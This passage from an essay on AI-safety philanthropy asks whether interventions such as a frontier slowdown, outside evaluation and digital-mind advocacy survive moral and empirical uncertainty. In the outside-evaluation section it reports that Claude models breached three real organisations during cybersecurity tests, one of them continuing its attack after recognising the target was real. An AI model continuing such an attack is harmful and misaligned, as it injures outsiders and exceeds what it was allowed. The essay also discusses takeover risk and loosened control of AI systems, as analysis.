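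In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the present race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the leading companies wrote the rules, a slowdown might also protect them from competitors, and this protection could matter for a very long time if it came near a lock-in event.

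If only people alive now count, a slowdown could be bad because it would delay cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that a one-year delay leads to 30 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses in expectation if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.375 percentage points. If the catastrophe in the example kills everyone, a slowdown with no risk of losing the lead lowers that chance by four points, far more than needed. If k is 0.27, the slowdown lowers the chance by only 0.22 points. That saves about 18 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 30 million lost to the delay, so the slowdown is bad on this view even though it reduces the risk.

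A slowdown therefore fails the screen, since reasonable people can disagree about whether k is above the threshold. The domain rule again depends on the donor's judgment, because the rival and the leading companies endanger the same people. She could justify supporting a slowdown that every leading developer joins, since k would then be small. It is much less clear that she could justify supporting a slowdown by a single country. The signatories' request for tools is easier to defend than a slowdown, because nobody has to use the tools. But a government might use them to hold back its rivals while its own companies kept going.

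### Outside evaluation

Outside evaluators are meant to find dangerous behaviour that a company would miss or keep quiet about. Amodei proposes giving them the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He has committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals follow.

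However, safety testing can do harm. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to be in a sealed simulation and were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped with the tests, left them connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the organisations learned of the breaches only when Anthropic contacted them.

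Anthropic traced the breaches to six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems mostly right, since the models had false information about where they were. But the oldest of the three models continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Better isolation would have prevented this, but the lack of it does not excuse the model's behaviour. The newest model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

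In the near term, the breaches show that evaluators need to isolate and monitor their tests, and that working with an outside partner creates new opportunities for misunderstanding. These are lessons about implementation. The breaches are not evidence about whether outside evaluation is good or bad in the long run, and neither is the good news that Anthropic looked for breaches because OpenAI had disclosed its own.

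As with the foundation's deception test, the main long-run worry is that a pass encourages a dangerous release. An outside evaluator's approval could also reassure regulators and customers. If, under some reasonable probability functions, outside evaluation encourages dangerous releases more often than it prevents them, it fails the screen.

People who believe in a constraint against harming can also object that a badly isolated test exposes outsiders to a new risk of attack without their consent, whereas the officer's switch in Unruh's vaccination case raised nobody's risk. A properly isolated test would largely meet this objection. It would also satisfy the domain rule if the domain is harm from AI systems over the next few years, because evaluators can observe many of the failures they are looking for and companies can fix them before release. The donor still has to judge how often passing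 a test will make a company careless, but she can study what companies do after tests.

### Advocacy for digital minds

If some AI systems have experiences, companies might mistreat enormous numbers of them. The welfare campaign DiGiovanni considers might prevent this and make AI systems more cooperative, but it might also make an AI takeover easier. He asks whether sufficiently powerful misaligned systems would cooperate at all, however well people had treated them.

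Let s be the chance that AI systems have experiences, m the good the campaign does if they have them, d the amount by which it raises the chance of a takeover, and L how bad a takeover would be. The campaign is then worth

s × m − d × L.

Suppose s is 0.2, m is 10 and L is 1,000. The campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of a takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If it lowers that chance by 0.1 points because AI systems become more cooperative, the campaign is worth +3. Nobody has a good way to measure effects this small, so the campaign fails the screen.

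The view that only humans matter is the most likely to make the campaign bad instead of good. On that view m is zero, so any increase in the chance of a takeover makes the campaign bad. Giving AI systems full moral weight raises m, and it may also lower L, because a future run by AI systems that live well would be less of a loss. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about m and L.

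The campaign also does badly under the domain rule. A donor might choose AI systems as her domain, but she can't ignore the takeover risk, because whether sympathy for AI systems would help them take over is about as speculative as whether they have experiences. The conflict is sharpest for campaigns against confining AI systems, because confinement failed when Claude reached the three organisations. The donor might do better with a narrower request, such as asking companies to store retired models instead of deleting them. This wouldn't loosen anyone's control over the models, but it would prevent much less mistreatment.

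### Preventing extreme suffering

Some people work on AI mainly to prevent *s-risks*, risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Michael St. Jules, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether AI safety work lowers these risks more than it raises them. He distinguishes *incidental* s-risks, where suffering is a by-product of people or AI systems pursuing other goals, from *agential* ones, where someone causes it deliberately. He fears that work against one kind could increase the other or a different existential risk.

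A commenter replied that it was clearly better for a researcher to study errors that could reverse the sign of an AI system's goal than for nobody to do so. Such an error would make the system pursue the opposite of what its developers wanted. This happened when OpenAI was training its early language model GPT-2, which began producing the text that people rated worst.

St. Jules agreed that learning about sign errors had been useful to him, but it had also made him more clueless about nearly every other intervention. If a sign error reversed its goal, a system that understands human values precisely might cause more suffering than one that takes no interest in people. Alignment research that got everything else right could then be worse than no research.

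The commenter answered that we are clueless only when there is a strong, specific case on each side, and compared this to firefighting, where nobody turns off the hose because wetting the wall might have unknown effects. If a project directly reduces a known s-risk and its other effects are unknown, the commenter thinks we should carry it out. St. Jules replied that in AI work there usually are specific reasons on both sides. He asks whether a reasonable person could think a project does harm, and assumes that one could until somebody has worked through the tradeoffs in detail. This test is close to the robustness screen, with the burden of proof on whoever claims a project passes.

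By the end, the commenter and St. Jules disagreed mainly about how often an intervention does good on some plausible views and no harm on any. The commenter thinks most technical safety research meets this standard, while St. Jules seems to think very little of it does. Work on sign errors is the best candidate, and it could reduce suffering without anyone having to decide how many people or AI systems should exist.

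Broader efforts to prevent s-risks are more likely to conflict with the total view. For example, limiting how far civilisation spreads would reduce the chance of vast suffering, but it could also prevent vast happiness. These efforts fail the screen. They also fail the domain rule, because their effects on future happiness are no more speculative than their effects on future suffering. Checking for sign errors seems to satisfy the domain rule, since its side effects are probably small and it also protects the people who use AI systems now.

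### Research, saving and building capacity

While working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reported that whenever he investigated an AI intervention, he concluded it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. He ended up working almost entirely on things like building knowledge and finding talented people. This approach appeals to many altruists who doubt the direct options. Our successors will probably be better informed and aware of more possibilities, so we can give them money, research and influence, and let them choose.

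In his June 2026 summary, DiGiovanni says that anyone who thinks such "meta" work can be justified without arbitrary judgments should do it instead of the popular interventions that can't be justified that way. He doubts that meta work can be, and he distinguishes high-footprint from low-footprint capacity-building.

Building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over AI policy have a high footprint. The argument for them is that the future tends to go better by our standards if more of its powerful people share our values. DiGiovanni replies that "how much power our values keep" is a very coarse description. To increase that power over the long run, we would have to influence a complicated series of events, many too far off to forecast. Drawing attention to powerful AI might also do harm.

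High-footprint work also has trouble with the moral half of the screen. If a campaign succeeds by giving one set of values more power, people with opposed values have less. Suppose people with the total view gain influence over space settlement at the expense of people with a suffering-focused view. The second group will expect worse decisions from then on, however wise the first group is. So the more effective a campaign is, the more clearly it fails on some serious view, unless it spreads something useful to everyone, such as better methods of reasoning.

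Low-footprint work includes saving money, getting to know a few influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. DiGiovanni agrees that it could help our successors find or carry out better projects. But if a donor saves her money for later, others may copy her and fail to fund something urgent. Someone who spends an evening looking for a robust AI intervention instead of reading about virtue ethics may become attached to a bad idea and later act on it. DiGiovanni admits that these worries can seem like nitpicking, but he thinks that's because we give special weight to the effects we intend and imagine our future selves as perfectly consistent with our present ones.

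DiGiovanni's reply is weaker here than elsewhere. The donor's example could lead others to miss an urgent opportunity, but it could just as easily lead them to avoid an urgent mistake. These two stories are nearly symmetrical, like Greaves's stories about the dictator, so there is a good case for treating them as simple cluelessness and judging the act by its intended benefit. He could answer that the symmetry isn't exact, but for a small private act, unlike a movement or a law, he would have to explain why one story is systematically more likely.

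*Beyond intervention and inaction*, another Forum post, accepts DiGiovanni's premises but argues that he overlooks exploration, such as interpretability research, early-warning systems and small tests in isolated environments. It argues that exploration at worst uses up time, money and computing power, and at best lets us discover how to tell whether our actions do good. If we do nothing, the post argues, the chance of discovering this is exactly zero.

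Both halves of this argument are too strong. Other people will study AI whatever one funder does, so the chance isn't zero if she does nothing. The downside can also be larger than the resources spent. The post gives isolated testing as an example of low-commitment exploration, but Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests reached three real organisations. Research results can spread too, and may help people who want to build more powerful systems.

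Even so, low-footprint research satisfies the domain rule if the domain is the quality of the funder's own later decisions and she keeps dangerous results private. Saving money can't pass the screen for the foundation, because it is already the foundation's default and an option can't be better than itself. For a donor whose default is to buy bednets, saving means that some children go without them, and a moral view that puts present need first would count that heavily against saving.

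### Doing good or doing little

Low-footprint research, checks for sign errors and properly isolated outside evaluation come closest to passing. They are also among the smaller interventions, so they may look safe only because they do little. Shrinking a project doesn't help it pass. The deception test was worth +20 under one probability function and −12 under the other. A version with a hundredth of the effect would be worth +0.2 and −0.12, so it would do less damage if it went wrong, but it would still fail.

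A smaller project comes closer to passing only if its side effects shrink by more than its benefit. Suppose a project's intended benefit is worth b on every function, and its side effects are worth between −u and +u. The project beats the default on every function only if b is greater than u. If b is 10 and u is 15, it fails. If a narrower version has a benefit of 4 and side effects between −1 and +1, its value ranges from 3 to 5, so it beats the default on all of those functions.

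Sign-error checks are the clearest example, because they address a specific fault and don't require anyone to change their plans. Isolated evaluation may be another, at least for harm in the next few years, and both do some good directly. Private research is harder to justify. A finding that nobody acts on has almost no side effects and almost no benefit. If someone acts on it, they will be carrying out one of the larger interventions, with its larger side effects. The research then helps only if it improves their choice by more than the harm those side effects could do, and DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can show this.

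The verdicts in the table are judgments based on these arguments. "Open" means the answer depends on which of two reasonable estimates the donor accepts.

| Intervention | Intended effect | Main backfire route | Moral view most likely to reverse the sign | Robustness screen | Domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | People keep control of AI systems | Faster AI development and complacent companies | Suffering-focused | Fails | Open for engineering work; passes for interpretability and theory |
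| Slowing frontier development | More time to make AI safe | A less careful rival takes the lead | Only people alive now | Fails | Passes if all leading developers join; otherwise open |
| Outside evaluation | Companies find and fix dangerous behaviour | False reassurance; harm from the tests themselves | Constraint against harming | Fails, but comes close if well isolated | Passes if well isolated |
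| Advocacy for digital minds | Less mistreatment of AI systems | Weaker control makes a takeover easier | Only humans matter | Fails | Fails, except for narrow requests |
| Preventing extreme suffering | Lower risk of vast suffering | Another s-risk or existential risk rises | Total view | Fails; checks for sign errors come close | Fails, except for checks for sign errors |
| Research, saving and building capacity | Wiser successors make better choices | Missed opportunities; misused influence or findings | Any view that loses influence, or one that puts present need first | Fails; low-footprint research comes close | Passes for low-footprint research; fails for movement-building |
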